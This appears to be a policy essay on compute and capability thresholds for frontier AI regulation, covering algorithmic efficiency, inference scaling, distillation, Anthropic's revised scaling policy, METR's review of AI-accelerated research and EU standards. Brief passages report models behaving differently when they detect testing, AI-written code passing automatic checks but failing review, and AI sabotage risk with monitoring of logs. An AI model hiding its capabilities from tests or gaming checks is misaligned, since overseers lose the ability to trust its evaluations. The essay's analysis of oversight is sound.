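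The measured rate of progress also depends on the performance target. A 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, had fallen 44-fold. But Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that better methods explain almost all of the gain when the target is hard and very little when it is easy, because early models could have reached an easy target with more compute.

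There is also evidence that g depends on the size of the run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute 72% of the gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern continues, developers working far below a legal threshold gain less from new methods than the formula predicts. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10²³.

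In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, now guesses that the true rate is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho thinks better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. A fixed threshold will go out of date even if g is uncertain, but a regulator needs a precise value of g to calculate the replacement.

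### The opposite drift

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it has recorded, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the EU's threshold. Budgets have also grown. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $10 billion would buy more than a thousand training runs of 10²⁵ operations, although much of the money presumably went on running models for customers.

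In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected, and guessed that the French firm Mistral had already passed the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch AI later listed Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵. Its list of models above the threshold, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models, including one from the oil company Aramco.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed compute thresholds. It projects the world's total AI compute, assumes a share for training, and divides that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). These counts include models that companies release only in China, which the EU wouldn't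 regulate, and leave out modified versions, which it might. Forecasts further ahead depend mostly on investment. For 2030, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives 61 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP if spending stalls and 528 if it booms.

Because of the two drifts, a single threshold can be too low and too high at once. OpenAI's original GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it above the EU threshold, and it scores 21.5 on the index that Scher used. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2025, scores 65.9 but used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. The index favours recent models because it includes tasks that nobody trained for in 2023, but that could hardly account for a threefold difference in score.

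European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Out-Law that large numbers of models probably exceed the threshold, and that DeepSeek has shown developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He suggested adjusting the threshold over time and adding benchmarks and other indicators of capability.

### Inference compute

A developer can also improve a model's answers without adding to its training compute, by letting it work longer on each one. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce many attempts from which a program picks the best.

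Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, counted in powers of ten:

effective training compute = pre-training + 0.7 × extra inference

If each tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance as much as 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8). Its training compute would still be below every threshold in force for systemic-risk or frontier models.

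The rule has limits. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't help, although OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It also makes every answer more expensive, and a 10,000-fold increase would be ruinous for a company with millions of users.

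Scher cites a paper in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A criminal group with a single target could afford many times that, and the price is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's rule, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none attaches any duty to inference. The three state laws also count only training compute.

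Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be difficult because, unlike training compute, it depends on how much each user chooses to use, so the same model could be under the threshold one day and over it the next. Ord suggests keeping 10²⁶ for most models and applying a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, to any model with the extra training that lets it benefit from long reasoning. That would be workable, but such training has become standard at the frontier, so the rule would come close to lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ for everyone.

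Developers can also use inference during training, by having a model reason at length about many problems and then training its successor on the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It searched through thousands of future positions to find better moves than its first choice, then learned to make those moves without searching. The EU's guidelines would count such computation for a general-purpose model if it generated private training data, so the gap in the EU's count is limited to inference after release.

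### Distillation

Distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. More recently, DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to train several smaller models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. This excludes the compute already used to train the smaller model before distillation.

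The smaller models lose some abilities faster than others. R1 scores 97.3% on a test of competition mathematics and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The distilled version with 32 billion parameters scores 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scores 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and for a narrow ability by much more. This is a problem for a regulator worried about one specific skill, such as writing malicious code, because a model could keep that skill and be mediocre at everything else.

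Distillation, however, can only copy a capability that already exists, so someone must first have trained the larger model, probably above the threshold. A regulator who examined that model would at least know what capabilities to expect in smaller ones. Developers can also make their strongest models harder to copy by refusing to sell access to them.

Lawmakers may have little warning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, which is less time than most legislatures need to amend a statute. Distillation is only one of the reasons the gap is this small.

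### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, which follows pre-training, a developer gives a model problems to solve and rewards successful attempts. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in all later training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, new techniques for training reasoning models made this later training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they allowed developers to cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance.

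In one illustration, GPT-4.5 is assumed to have cost around $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training. With the new techniques, the same performance would have required only $20 million for pre-training and the same $2 million for post-training. OpenAI used the savings to build GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, including coding. If OpenAI had kept to the pattern of earlier versions, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

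Only OpenAI knows which side of 10²⁶ operations these models are on. Epoch AI's list gives GPT-4.5 a low-precision estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵. If that is right, neither GPT-4.5 nor its more capable successor would count as a frontier model under the state laws. But at Heim and Koessler's price, $200 million would buy nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which would put GPT-4.5 well over the threshold.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, or less than 6.3 × 10²⁵. Most of the leading models of the previous two years were therefore probably below California's threshold of 10²⁶ when the state adopted it in September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was further below it, at about 4 × 10²⁴. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, but Epoch AI's speculative figure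 for o1 is ten times higher, which would put the two models on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

This gap may close by itself. The laws count reinforcement learning, and developers have been expanding it so fast that Epoch AI expected it to become a large part of total training compute within about a year. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index of capabilities in September 2026, but its score doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used to train it.

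Public compute estimates for 2026 models are scarce. One forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos 5. If the guess is even roughly right, the largest models are again far above both thresholds, but later models trained with less compute may not be.

### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that governments should not rely on compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents the argument to policymakers. It starts with fields where thresholds work, such as medicine, where doctors have good evidence that a low birth weight endangers a baby. Hooker argues that training compute has no such direct link to harm.

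The argument against a compute threshold is that compute doesn't determine capability. Developers also improve models with cleaner data, better designs and further training, and small models often beat larger ones. Capability also doesn't determine risk, which depends too on what data the developer used, what safety work it did and where people deploy the model. Cohere adds that nobody had settled how to count operations. It expects developers to game a fixed threshold, and regulators to spend their time on large but harmless models instead of examining present-day harms.

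Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere mainly compares models by number of parameters, pointing out, for example, that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. A model with few parameters can still use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text, so these examples are better evidence against a limit on size than against a limit on compute. Cohere also said in July 2024 that no existing model was likely to meet the thresholds. That was probably wrong for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 had passed more than a year earlier.

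Hooker's central point has nonetheless held up well. The relationship between compute and capability has shifted repeatedly since 2024, especially with reasoning models, and a fixed number in a statute can't keep up. Efficiency gains make even the kind of first filter Heim and Koessler favour miss dangerous models, which is worse than a false alarm. Cohere's suggestions include changing thresholds over time, combining them with other measures, and properly defining how compute is counted, but it doesn't propose abolishing thresholds outright.

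### Repairs and what they cost

A legislature could require officials to reconsider the threshold at fixed intervals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold but contains no formula for doing so. The paper also reports a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

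Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that change would roughly halve the number of models above the line by the end of 2028. If Epoch AI's estimates of 3.8 and 3.4 × 10²⁵ are right, it would also put GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet below the line. It would still not catch DeepSeek, which is already below it. Moving a single threshold can reduce false alarms or misses, but not both. A revised threshold can also go out of date quickly, since if efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold between reviews two years apart. More frequent reviews would help, but companies plan large training runs well ahead and want to know which rules will apply. US officials had the same problem with export limits on computers, which they raised repeatedly.

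The law could instead set its threshold relative to the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would stop covering a capability once the leading developers had moved well past it, even if the capability were still dangerous. One company could also exempt its rivals by training a much larger model. With Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and xAI's training run would have exempted OpenAI's GPT-4o. Developers would have to know the size of their competitors' largest runs, which companies rarely publish, so the regulator would need to collect the figures and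 announce the threshold.

An efficiency-adjusted threshold would fall by a factor of g each year to keep covering the same capability. This is the only numerical repair that directly addresses the misses, but it depends entirely on g, which nobody can measure well. Starting from 10²⁶ in October 2023, the date of Biden's order, the threshold after three years would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ if g is 3, and 10²³ if g is 10. Across Ho's whole interval for g, from 2 to 50, it would range from about 1.3 × 10²⁵ down to 8 × 10²⁰.

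At 10²³ the rule would cover hundreds of models, many from small firms and universities. If the gains are larger for large runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, a uniform adjustment would also be too strict for these smaller developers. A regulator could try to assess each developer's efficiency separately, but it would have to inspect training methods that companies guard as trade secrets.

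The Commission can already designate a model below its compute threshold, and Regnier's proposal to use capability benchmarks would make that power easier to apply. Tests measure what a model can do, whether its developer used distillation, reinforcement learning or better data. They can also capture some of the effect of inference compute if testers pay for long runs. But testers need a finished model, and someone has to decide which of the hundreds of models below the threshold are worth testing.

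A law could also impose duties on a developer regardless of the size of any single model. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists revenue as a possible substitute for a compute count, and the state laws already use revenue alongside a compute count. Another option is total research spending. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. GPT-5's final run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the whole project, including experiments, probably used more compute. OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A trigger based on that budget would have covered OpenAI in both years without anyone having to measure GPT-5's compute.

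Such a rule would apply to every minor model from a large company unless the law made exceptions. It would also miss capable developers with modest budgets. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, so a threshold set to separate Anthropic from ordinary start-ups could easily exempt the other two companies. Once a company has published a model for download, people who have never spent anything on research can modify it.

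## Limits defined by what a model can do

A *capability threshold* is a limit defined by what a model can do in tests, regardless of how much compute its developer used. A good test would therefore catch a model like DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which outperforms the original GPT-4 on a fraction of the compute. Governments have written few of these thresholds. Most appear in *safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. California now requires the largest developers to publish and follow these documents. In most cases, a developer whose model crosses a threshold has to add safeguards but may continue building.

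### From a harm to a cut-off

Writing a capability threshold involves naming a harm, choosing tasks to represent it, getting the model's best performance on those tasks, setting a cut-off and attaching a consequence. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds built roughly this way. The first concerns chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. For models that cross it, Anthropic commits to classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), controls on who can get exemptions from them, continual searches for weaknesses, and security against theft of the model.

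The harm and the consequence are fairly clear, but the steps between them are much less clear. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need substitutes, such as questions about laboratory procedures. Someone then has to decide what score counts as "significant" help. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will be used to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

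Its second, higher threshold covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. The fourth, on automated research, led to a public dispute in 2026.

Even with good tasks, whether a model crosses a cut-off depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A rule that took effect at a time horizon of one hour would therefore cover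 the model if it used the 50% success rate, but not if it used 80%.

### How a company's own policy gets legal force

Companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU act's code of practice calls for similar documents. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement and publish a framework that covers how it assesses risk thresholds and applies safeguards, and to review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

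The state can therefore penalise a company for breaking its own rules, but the company decides what those rules are. A developer that sets its cut-offs high has less to comply with than a more cautious competitor. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a fair point, since a legislature that wrote specific tests into a statute in 2024 would have had to replace most of them by now. But under this approach, California can't enforce a safeguard that no company has promised.

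The best-known framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, may not be the one California enforces. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so an accident that killed a hundred people could easily meet the statute's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

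### Errors in the tests

A test shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, and drawing out its full ability, which researchers call *elicitation*, takes effort. In its public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy, to October 2024, and admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and the testers keep the best, and letting the model reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated its models, but any customer could have used both techniques.

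Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late, to give its staff time to improve elicitation, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. This probably gives better tests, but a model can now improve for twice as long before anyone checks it. The original policy addressed this problem with a safety margin: tests were supposed to give warning a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In one domain the tests weren't designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic conceded that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

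A test *saturates* when models do so well on it that it no longer shows how capable they are. METR estimated in March 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. The estimate would have been precise enough to show that the model was above a four-hour cut-off, but not whether it was above a 40-hour one. METR has been developing longer tasks, which are expensive to make because a person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

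Without a usable test, a company has to rely on judgement. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August.

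Staff surveys are one substitute, but so far a poor one. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a survey of how its employees worked with the model to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

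Some tests measure the wrong thing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) found that code written by AI agents often passed every automatic check but very rarely passed a manual review. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time-horizon benchmark provides almost no substantive evidence about what AI will do in the world. All of its tasks can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on a scarce resource. These are good reasons to doubt that a model with a five-hour horizon can replace an employee for five hours. They matter less for some harms that worry regulators, such as cyberattacks, because an attacker's code has to break into a system but doesn't have to pass a colleague's review.

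Finally, a test measures what a model could do on the day of the test. Users can later make the model much more capable at little cost by adding tools, writing better instructions or fine-tuning it. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified model, but not when outsiders discover how to get much more from the old one.

### One success in a hundred attempts

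Suppose a framework counts a model as safe if it completes some dangerous task in fewer than 10% of attempts, and testers measure 5%. The model passes. But a user can try repeatedly, and needs only one success. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.95, so if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

or about 99.4%. Fourteen attempts are enough for a better than even chance.

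To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts down to 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, a hundred times lower than the measured rate. Testers would need to see about 5,800 attempts without a success to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. They could run that many attempts at a short programming exercise, but hardly at a task that takes the model a day.

Real attempts aren't fully independent. A model that lacks some essential fact will fail every time, and a 5% average could mean that it always completes five variants of the task in a hundred and never completes the others, so repeating any one variant wouldn't help. The user also has to recognise a success, which is easy when breaking into a computer, but checking a recipe for a pathogen takes laboratory work each time. A limit per attempt is therefore most misleading for harms like hacking, where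 failed attempts take little effort and successes are obvious. A better cut-off would specify how many attempts a plausible attacker could make and limit the chance of success over all of them.

### Thresholds rewritten in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's log shows how often a company can revise thresholds that it wrote for itself. The table leaves out purely procedural changes.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
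|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could greatly help moderately resourced state weapons programmes; research threshold split into automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress | To clarify which capabilities need more than the existing safeguards |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders, or any insider whom a state has compromised | Described as a minor revision |
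| February 2026 | Full rewrite; the company no longer commits to meeting the full safeguards whatever its competitors do | One developer cannot control the overall risk |
| April 2026 | "Doubling the rate of progress" now refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |

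The February rewrite changed what Anthropic must do when a model reaches a threshold more than it changed the thresholds themselves. According to GovAI, Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits to the recommendations only when it is confident that competitors are following them. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

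In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competition has some force, but the problem was foreseeable in 2023, and the company concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. If the argument is right, it mostly supports legislation. Anthropic more or less accepts this, since it writes that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. SB 53 doesn't give outside bodies that role. Anthropic rewrote its policy less than two months after the law took effect, and the law could not have preserved the old commitment because it enforces whatever framework a company currently has.

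### The dispute over AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's research threshold is unusual because it includes numbers. Models meet it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is responsible for a substantial part of the acceleration.

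Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, a developer's effective scale grows ninefold a year, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9²).

The April clarification mattered a great deal, because Anthropic would probably have crossed this threshold long before the autumn of 2026 if it had referred to researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers must work roughly ten times as fast for overall progress to double. Some progress comes from growing compute, so progress from better methods has to speed up by a factor of two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to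 nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten.

Anthropic denied in its August risk report that its models had reached the threshold, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). From 12 August to 29 October, METR researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of it to AI and thought the true speedup could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

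On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". It also judged that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

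Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, personally thought the evidence showed that it already had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a 5 November statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy.

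Because the definition includes the words "observe or expect", Anthropic could declare the threshold met based on a forecast, without conceding that its August denial had been wrong. The measurements don't show whether the denial was wrong. On the company's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which easily includes the cut-off of 2. Shortly before, Anthropic had reported 1.7 without the newest unreleased models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and METR warned that progress in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. The policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, so a slow baseline would make the threshold look closer than it is.

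With this much uncertainty, "expect" is probably the most useful part of the definition. A company that had to prove a doubling before acting might not act until half a year or more after crossing the threshold.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In the same statement, McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing the evidence could worsen the risk it documents, but that reason would not apply if Anthropic disclosed the evidence confidentially to a regulator.

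METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt whether METR can serve as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to its employees', but this too is at the company's discretion.

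Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow its research. At this level, it plans to pursue ambitious security projects, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behaviour, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and have outsiders review its reports. Under the stricter recommendations for the industry, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

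### Moonshot's partial removal of a capability

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to reduce that risk by making its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking. No law required this, although China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware a week earlier. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot had found that hacking material and exercises in finding software vulnerabilities had got into its training data. It removed them from the text used midway through training and from the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept the general programming material.

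The test required models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the released model scored 81.0% and a similar version trained without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The released model still outperformed its predecessor, so the restrictions cancelled only part of the improvement between the two. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from ordinary programming skill, which hacking relies on heavily and which Moonshot deliberately kept. Removing much more of it might have required making the model a much worse programmer, which few customers would want.

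Repeated attempts weaken the limit further. If each independent attempt had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time, which is higher than the unrestricted version's success rate on a single attempt.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing a downloadable model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, so it permits more dangerous models as the frontier advances. The company also planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

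## Technical standards and codes of practice

Legislators who don't want companies to set their own tests, but lack the expertise to write them, can leave the details to a standards organisation. The statute sets a general goal, such as adequate cybersecurity, and the organisation specifies what a company must do to meet it. In the EU, the result can become a *harmonised standard*, which gives any company that follows it a presumption of conformity. Regulators must then assume that the company meets the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show in some other way that it complies.

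A standard of this kind only spells out how to carry out duties that the law already imposes, and doesn't limit how capable a model may be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a limit, because its signatories promise not to proceed when a risk exceeds a level they have set themselves.

### The European path

The AI Act relies on standards mainly for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for. The European Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The category can therefore include a simple program and exclude a frontier model that nobody uses for such purposes.

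The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, which goes out for public comment (the "enquiry") and then normally to a formal vote. Once CEN and CENELEC have published the standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins only after this citation.

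The early dates below come from *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the European Union slide presentation on the committee's work. The dates for the first finished standard come from the tracking service Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | EU publishes the AI Act itself |
| Spring 2025 | Commission issues a new request, due by August 2026 |
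| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shorten their procedure |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus takes effect and postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

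The committee started work more than a year before the final law existed. In its presentation, it blames the delay on the subject's complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that by April 2025, the month of the first deadline, CEN-CENELEC expected to finish in 2026. The second deadline left no slack, because the first high-risk rules were due to start that same month.

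In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC therefore took emergency measures. They set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts, and decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version. A draft could thus be published with a flaw that someone had already pointed out. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

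Only one of the five foundational standards was ready when the first high-risk rules were supposed to start. The other four cover risk management, cybersecurity, trustworthiness and conformity assessment.

### What the postponement changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It took effect six days before the original 2026 date. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

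For some systems, the delay may extend beyond the new dates. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Assuming the cut-off moves with the rules, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay exempt indefinitely. Most AI products change too often for that, but a maker of specialised equipment might have a good reason to keep an old design unchanged.

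The new dates are fixed, so the rules will start even if the remaining standards are late again. Companies may doubt this because the EU has already postponed the rules once over late standards.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the Act provides for a code of practice. The code's chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of this chapter, and they say on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it took nine months.

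The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The Omnibus confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on an approved code to show how they comply.

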